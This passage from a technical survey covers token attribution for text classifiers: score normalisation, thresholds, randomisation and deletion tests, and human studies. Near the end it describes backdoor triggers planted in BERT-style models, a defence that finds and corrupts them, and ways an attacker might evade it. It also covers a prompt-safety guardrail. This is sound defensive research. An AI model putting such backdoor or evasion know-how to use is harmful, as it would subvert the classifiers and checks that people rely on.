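$$\text{division by the maximum: } s_i\ge\tau\max_j s_j,\qquad \text{min-max: } s_i\ge\min_j s_j+\tau\,(\max_j s_j-\min_j s_j).$$

In "not good film", a threshold of 0.2 after min-max normalisation corresponds to a raw score of −0.8. It selects "film", which has no influence, and would also select a word with a score of −0.5, even though such a word counts against the class. After division by the maximum, the same threshold corresponds to a raw score of 0.8 and selects only "good". Both rules select at least one token whenever any score is positive, so they can't identify texts that lack strong evidence.

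A threshold of 0.2 was common in research on locating objects. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argue that a fixed threshold is misleading because the best value depends on the data and the network. They divide the images into a training set with only class labels, a small tuning set with object locations, and a final test set. Choosing settings by their test results would break this protocol. When they gave every method the same tuning data and its own best threshold, five newer methods showed no major improvement over CAM.

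However, they used min-max throughout, and Kim and colleagues show that this choice can affect the ranking of methods. On the bird photographs, Hide-and-Seek, which hides random patches during training, scored 60.58 with min-max, slightly below CAM's 61.13. With division by the maximum, it scored 65.37, above CAM's 62.37. Normalisation matters because the metric picks the single best threshold for all images, and each rule shifts each image by a different amount while keeping the order within it.

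Choe and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no single threshold. For text, let $P(\tau)$ be the share of selected tokens that are truly important, for example because a researcher planted them, and $R(\tau)$ the share of important tokens that the threshold selects. Going through the thresholds from high to low, the average precision is

$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_l P(\tau_l)\,\big(R(\tau_l)-R(\tau_{l-1})\big).$$

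If we compute this for each text separately, all normalisation rules that keep the order of the scores give the same result. If we pool the tokens from all texts first, the result depends on how we scaled the texts relative to each other.

Islam and Surdeanu applied the tuning approach to text, detecting unsafe prompts to a language model and marking the words responsible. They chose thresholds for LIME and SHAP that maximised the F1 score on held-out texts, and applied them unchanged to the test texts. With the larger classifier, SHAP's F1 score was 45.94 on prompts from the same source as the training data, but only 32.16 and 20.94 on two other datasets. Part of this fall may come from the classifier, which also makes more mistakes on those datasets, but a threshold tuned on one dataset needs checking before use on another.

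A model trained directly on word labels reached 79.60 on the first dataset. The comparison favours that model because the same procedure, based on GPT-4o-mini, produced both the training and test labels. High agreement with these labels also doesn't show that the classifier used the selected words.

We can instead set a threshold from the classifier's behaviour, without word labels. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) finds, for each held-out image, the smallest set of top-scored features that preserves the original prediction. One version records the total absolute score of that set and picks a total that was enough for a chosen share of the images. For text, we could keep tokens from each held-out review, highest score first, until the classifier returns its original label, then choose a total score that is enough for 90% of the reviews. Since these totals depend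 on the scale, we would have to normalise new texts in the same way. This method would also have any weakness of the deletion method, because a review with most of its words missing is an unusual input.

### Choosing a rule and reporting it

The safest default for displaying a single text is to divide each score by the largest absolute score among the words. With a two-colour scale centred on zero, this keeps the signs and leaves irrelevant words uncoloured. Grad-CAM with ReLU produces no negative scores, so dividing by the maximum and using a single colour is enough. Min-max scaling is a poor choice for displaying signed scores, and softmax exaggerates small differences between large scores.

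Ranking the tokens within one text requires no normalisation. Raw scores avoid the ties that ReLU creates, and absolute values make sense only if evidence for and against the class should count equally. Comparing texts requires either raw scores or scores normalised by a single constant for the whole dataset. The threshold for selecting tokens should be chosen using held-out texts. If it is applied to raw scores or scores on a shared scale, a text can have no selected tokens.

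A report should state the formula, the divisor and how negative scores were handled. It should also say whether special tokens were included in the scaling, how and when word pieces were joined, and whether scores were scaled within one text or across many. If a threshold was used, the report should give its value and the data used to choose it.

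## Tests of faithfulness and usefulness

Grad-CAM has a good reputation on images, and it is tempting to rely on that reputation when applying the method to text. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. On images, Grad-CAM's heatmaps reflect what the network used.
2. Scores on token embeddings come from the same method.
3. What makes the method work in an image network also holds in a text transformer.

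If all three were true, scores on embeddings would probably be faithful too. The evidence supports none of them fully.

### Randomising an image network

Grad-CAM's reputation for faithfulness comes largely from two tests that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A heatmap that explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it learned. In one test, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

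Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation map. Since adding this one step to Grad-CAM made it fail, a variant of Grad-CAM needs its own test.

Grad-CAM's pass has limits too. On one of the four similarity measures, which compares the visual structure of two images, its heatmaps for the Inception v3 network stayed about as similar after randomisation as those of the two methods that failed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass because its heatmaps would change with the weights, but they would explain nothing. In the blocked-strip experiment, Grad-CAM highlighted animals in a part of the image that the network could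 not use, so its heatmaps don't always show what the network used.

A failed randomization check is also hard to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model's weights, and cites earlier work in which the same method did well or badly depending on the model and task.

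The per-token form at the input is gradient × input, which Adebayo and colleagues tested separately, with mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmap after they randomised several blocks of the network. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. With the signs included, however, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Grad-CAM's result therefore doesn't extend to the per-token form. The pooled form uses Grad-CAM's formula, but the test covered the last convolutional layer of an image network, not the input of a transformer.

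### Randomising a text model

The outline of the bird survives because the heatmap multiplies each gradient by the image itself. A black pixel has the value 0 and scores 0 whatever the weights are. The same multiplication should do less harm in text. Suppose randomisation turns the gradient at token $i$ into noise whose entries are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$. The product then has

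$$\text{mean}(g_i\cdot e_i)=0,\qquad \text{standard deviation}(g_i\cdot e_i)=\sigma\,\|e_i\|.$$

The sign of the score becomes random, and only the length of the token's vector still influences the score. Words don't have zero vectors, and after LayerNorm all vectors have similar lengths, apart from the effect of the learned scale and shift, so the scores can retain little of the input's structure.

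Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the randomisation test on text in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and randomised it from the classification head down to the first layer, with ten random trials per layer. They scored tokens using integrated gradients, with and without the final multiplication by $e_i-b_i$. In both versions, the median cosine similarity between scores before and after randomisation was close to zero. They attribute this to summing over embedding dimensions, which lets positive and negative terms cancel.

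They conclude that saliency scores are more sensitive to the weights in text than in images. But they mainly measured visual similarity for images and cosine similarity for text, which weakens the comparison. When they used rank correlation for both, it fell to about zero for images as well. They also used only about ten texts and didn't report gradient × input for text. The experiment makes it likely that gradient × input would pass on BERT, but passing would not prove that it is faithful, since it often missed the decisive token in the planted-shortcut experiments on BERT.

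Another test used a method closer to Grad-CAM on embeddings. Malkiel, Ginzburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps*, explain why a BERT model considers two product descriptions similar. They differentiate the similarity score with respect to the sum $x_i$ of each token's word and position vectors, multiply entry by entry, and apply min-max scaling to the results. In their formula, ReLU comes before the sum over dimensions:

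$$s_i=\sum_k\max(g_{i,k}\,x_{i,k},\,0).$$

When ReLU is applied before the sum, negative terms no longer cancel positive ones. If the gradient were normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ at every token, the expected score would be $\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_k|x_{i,k}|$. With 768 entries of similar size, the actual score would usually lie within about 5% of this value. The ranking would then depend mostly on the size of the vectors, so this could bring back the problem that Adebayo and colleagues found in images.

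Malkiel and colleagues report that their method passes the randomisation test, but they show only two examples. With a randomly initialised BERT, the method highlighted connecting words and full stops, and matched "cuffs" with "pleats". With the trained model, it matched "denim" with "jeans". A random network has random embeddings as well as random gradients, so the test can't show whether the ranking would change if the embeddings stayed the same. The researchers also judged the outcome by whether the highlighted words made sense, which is a test of plausibility.

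### The objection to deletion tests

Since randomisation sets such a low bar, most evidence about faithfulness comes from hiding or revealing tokens. Two common scores compare the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$ before and after the change:

$$\text{sufficiency}=p_{\hat y}(\text{full text})-p_{\hat y}(\text{top tokens only}),$$
$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p_{\hat y}(\text{full text})-p_{\hat y}(\text{text without top tokens}).$$

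A good explanation has low sufficiency, meaning that the top tokens alone preserve the prediction, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing those tokens sharply weakens it.

The main objection to removing tokens is that a text with half its words missing looks nothing like the training data. The usual version of this objection is that the probability could fall because the text is strange, as well as because information was lost. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that this version is too weak because, for a particular trained model, removing the tokens is clearly what caused the fall.

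In their own version, the output on such a text depends partly on factors other than the training data. For example, a BERT classifier might be trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Hiding the word leaves only [MASK], which never occurred in the training data for this task. The probability the model returns for [MASK] therefore depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. Any importance score that compares a word with [MASK] partly reflects those weights and settings, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

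The size of the problem depends on how we remove tokens. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured accuracy. They compared five ways of removing a token:

- blocking all attention to it
- replacing it with [MASK]
- cutting it out, which shortens the text
- setting its embedding to zero
- averaging the predictions over substitutes that a language model proposes

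Blocking attention and using [MASK] lowered accuracy the least. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than [MASK], which is another reason to distrust them as substitutes for missing words. Averaging over plausible substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange the altered input is, though, because a fluent substitute can change the text's meaning.

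### Retraining, random baselines and planted tokens

One reply to the objection is to make incomplete texts part of the training data. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left and the original label. This raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on normal texts by only 0.7 points on average. It also changed which explanation methods did well. These are the results for SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, with probabilities in percentage points:

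| Method | Sufficiency, normal training | Sufficiency, with incomplete texts | Comprehensiveness, normal training | Comprehensiveness, with incomplete texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |

Anchors looks for a small set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction. It beats LIME on sufficiency after normal training but does worse than LIME when training includes incomplete texts. Integrated gradients falls far behind on a normally trained model but comes close to the other methods on the model retrained with incomplete texts. A ranking of methods can therefore depend on how the model handles texts it never saw in training.

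Random search has the best scores in the table, although it uses no theory of how the model works. It tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best test score. Across five datasets, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, with about 1,000 model passes each. Its negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident with a few selected words than with the whole text. A good score can therefore come from finding fragments to which the model overreacts.

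After retraining, the scores explain the retrained model, so they don't help someone who must explain a classifier already in use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts this limitation. It defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of changes to the text and the model's training covered such changes. By this definition, deletion tests on an ordinary fine-tuned classifier can't establish faithfulness.

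Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare the top-scored tokens with random ones without changing the model. They keep only the top 20% of the tokens and calculate how much of the prediction remains. Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. If "gorgeous seductive" alone gets 0.72, these two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the top-scored tokens beat, so uninformative scores would get about 50%.

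They also remove the remaining tokens in two ways, by deleting them or by replacing them with words from other texts. In the example, replacement lowers the preserved signal from 79% to 39%. Across seven language models and four English datasets, the choice between deletion and replacement sometimes reversed the result. With attention scores from Llama 3.2 on the SNLI task, the win rate was 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deletion leaves too little of the text.

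In the deletion test, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradient scores. Some of the 18 were barely different from chance, but gradient scores for GPT-2 on SNLI had a win rate of only 29.5%. According to Basu and Chakraborty, the gradient scores often favoured function words at the start of the sentence. The tested models generate text, so the result may not carry over to BERT classifiers.

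Without a random baseline, such failures can look like successes, because removing almost anything hurts a model. In a related experiment on reasoning steps, removing the steps marked as important gave Llama-70B a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on a set of common-sense questions, but those steps beat random ones only 19% of the time.

Soft deletion, another attempt to make the test gentler, introduced its own bias. It keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's saliency score, and otherwise replaces it with a zero vector. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with larger scores keeps more of the text and can do better for that reason alone. For example, the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 rank three tokens in the same order as their squares, 0.81, 0.49 and 0.16, but the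 original scores keep 2 tokens on average and the squares keep only 1.46.

Their correction raises all scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same share $\pi$ of the tokens on average:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi.$$

With this correction, the two sets of scores in the example get the same result. They apply it to a range of values of $\pi$, and no method was consistently best on their version of sufficiency. ReLU sets some Grad-CAM scores to exactly zero, and these stay zero for every positive $\alpha$. If half the tokens score zero, no positive $\alpha$ can keep more than half the text. The test still replaces tokens with zero vectors, which did badly in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

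Planting a token that decides the label avoids most of these problems, because the researcher knows which word matters without deleting it. However, this test gives little information about texts in which many words each contribute something. For an ordinary classifier, it seems best to compare keeping the top-scored tokens with keeping random sets of the same size, using at least two ways of removing the rest. If the result depends on how tokens are removed, it is too weak to support a claim of faithfulness.

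### What people find convincing

People can judge whether highlighted words look like good reasons for a prediction, but they can't see whether the model used them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni put nine explanation methods before human judges in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, the study that introduced Grad-CAM-Text. They explained convolutional text classifiers, not transformers, and set three tasks:

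- **Finding the better model:** participants saw the words that two classifiers of different quality relied on, and chose the more reasonable classifier.
- **Guessing a confident prediction:** participants saw only the three strongest pieces of evidence and guessed the predicted class.
- **Resolving an uncertain prediction:** participants saw evidence for and against the predicted class, along with the probabilities, and guessed the true class.

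One dataset contained Amazon reviews, which 367 crowd workers judged. The other contained abstracts of computer science, mathematics and physics papers, which 121 people with a background in these or related subjects judged. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. A method gained 1 point for a confident correct answer and lost 1 point for a confident wrong one, while unsure answers counted for half a point. The table shows average scores for the methods most useful for comparison. DeepLIFT, like LRP, passes the output back through the network, but compares the text with a reference input.

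| Method | Better model: reviews | abstracts | Confident: reviews | abstracts | Uncertain: reviews | abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME, words | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
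| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Grad-CAM-Text did well only when participants had to guess a confident prediction. On reviews, it was about as good as LIME. It worked equally well when the classifier was wrong, scoring 0.66, whereas DeepLIFT's score fell from 0.47 for correct predictions to −0.01 for wrong ones. This suggests that Grad-CAM-Text finds evidence specific to the predicted class. Part of its success on abstracts comes from showing phrases instead of single words, since random phrases scored 0.29 on them.

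Grad-CAM-Text did not help people recognise the worse model. It had the highest score on reviews, 0.07, but this was not significantly better than random words, and participants hardly agreed with one another. The method also did not help them correct uncertain predictions. When the classifier was wrong, every method had a negative score, and on abstracts Grad-CAM-Text scored −0.45, worse than the −0.25 for random phrases. Convincing evidence for the wrong class may have led people to agree with the mistake.

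Participants also judged explanations on features unrelated to the model. When two explanations were of similar quality, they preferred the one with more highlighted text, and some marked down fragments that began or ended in an odd place.

Even the task on which Grad-CAM-Text succeeded doesn't test faithfulness directly. If a classifier relied on the planted token "onea", a faithful explanation would show "onea", and nobody could guess the class from it. An unfaithful explanation that showed "charming" would score perfectly. The human ratings in Malkiel and colleagues' study don't test faithfulness directly either, because they measure agreement with human expectations. Five judges rated explanations of 100 text pairs from 1 to 5, giving an average of 4.3 to gradients multiplied by embeddings, 3.9 to gradients alone and 3.5 to integrated gradients.

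The two qualities may be largely unrelated. Basu and Chakraborty compared the win rate with the overlap between the top-scored tokens and the words that people had marked as reasons. In three language models, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not one above 0.14. Agreement with human judgements is a reasonable goal for a display meant to persuade, but poor evidence that the scores are faithful.

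### Whether token scores help in practice

Even a faithful score may not be useful. A common criticism of attribution methods is that people have rarely learned anything new about a model from them. A heatmap shows which parts of one input mattered for one prediction, so it gives little guidance about inputs unlike those already examined. Testing the model on a varied set of examples could often reveal as much, but hardly anyone has compared the two approaches. For example, in the doctor and nurse classifier, one of Grad-CAM's best-known successes, the heatmaps suggested that the network relied on gender, but a table of its errors on male nurses and female doctors could have suggested the same.

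Token scores have helped people find adversarial examples, which are texts written to make a model fail. People trying to fool a language classifier used the scores to decide which words to change. The search took a lot of human work and covered only texts close to the original.

Token scores may be more useful when a program acts on them directly. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, use them against backdoors. An attacker who trains a model can make it respond to a trigger, usually a rare string such as "cf". The model works normally until the trigger appears in a text, and then it returns the class that the attacker chose. The defence looks for a token that dominates both the attention weights and the gradients:

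$$s_i=(a_i-\bar a)\,\frac{\|g_i\|}{\bar g}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the total attention that token $i$ receives from all tokens, averaged over heads and layers, $\|g_i\|$ is the gradient norm at its embedding, and $\bar a$ and $\bar g$ are the averages of $a_i$ and $\|g_i\|$ over the text. The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so $\bar a$ is always 1. A token with $a_i=4$ and three times the average gradient norm scores (4 − 1) × 3 = 9, while one with $a_i=1.2$ and a gradient norm 10% above average scores (1.2 − 1) × 1.1 = 0.22.

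If the highest token score in a text exceeds a threshold, the program inserts or replaces one or two characters in that token and classifies the text again. For BERT and DistilBERT, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the highest scores in texts known to be clean, so the program also alters about 5% of clean texts. For ALBERT, another small relative of BERT, the threshold is the 65th percentile, so the program alters about 35% of them.

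Das and colleagues tested their defence against three attacks on three models and three datasets. In 24 of the 27 combinations, at most 2.7% of the attacks still worked. On BERT with SST-2, retraining the model on clean data left the success rate at 100%, while the defence reduced it to zero for all three attacks. Accuracy on clean texts usually changed little. The worst case was ALBERT on SST-2 against an attack that learns its own word substitutions, which still worked 20.1% of the time. Accuracy in that case was 81.5%, about ten points lower than with other defences. On AG News, scoring tokens by attention and gradients together stopped more attacks than using either alone.

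These results fit the planted-shortcut experiments, in which the gradient norm was good at finding one conspicuous token in BERT. They also share their limitation, because Das and colleagues assume short, rare triggers. An attacker can instead use a sentence structure or a writing style, which leaves the defence no single token to corrupt. An attacker who knows about the defence might also train the model to keep the trigger's attention or gradient low. The defence is the clearest practical success among these examples, but it isn't Grad-CAM, because it never multiplies the gradient by the embedding and doesn't use signs.

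Islam and Surdeanu's prompt-safety guardrail, a classifier that checks prompts before they reach a language model, explains its decisions without gradients. It has a shared transformer encoder with two heads, one that labels the prompt safe or unsafe and one that labels each word. To get word labels for training, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini both why a prompt was safe and why it was unsafe, and requested the relevant words each time. They used GPT-4o-mini's answers only if these accepted the correct premise and rejected the false one, and kept the words that appeared in both answers.

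Training on word labels may also help the classifier itself. A version of the guardrail with 304 million parameters, trained on one dataset of prompts, reached an F1 score of 69.98 on a different dataset of chatbot conversations, compared with 61.24 for the same encoder without the word labels. The guardrail also used a special training loss, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

To check faithfulness, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words that the guardrail had marked most confidently as unsafe. On the dataset the guardrail was trained on, the F1 score for unsafe prompts fell from 87.75 to 66.11 with one word masked and to 37.8 with three. On another dataset, with a guardrail trained for it, masking three words lowered the score only from 87.97 to 77.68.

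The marked words clearly influence the verdict, but the test does not compare them with random words or with the words that LIME and SHAP select. It also counts every masked prompt as unsafe, even if masking has removed the harmful part and "safe" is now the right answer. The two heads share an encoder, but the head that marks words is not constrained to mark the ones that the safety head used. If the safety verdict depended on a strange shortcut, the guardrail could still mark the words that GPT-4o-mini would have chosen.
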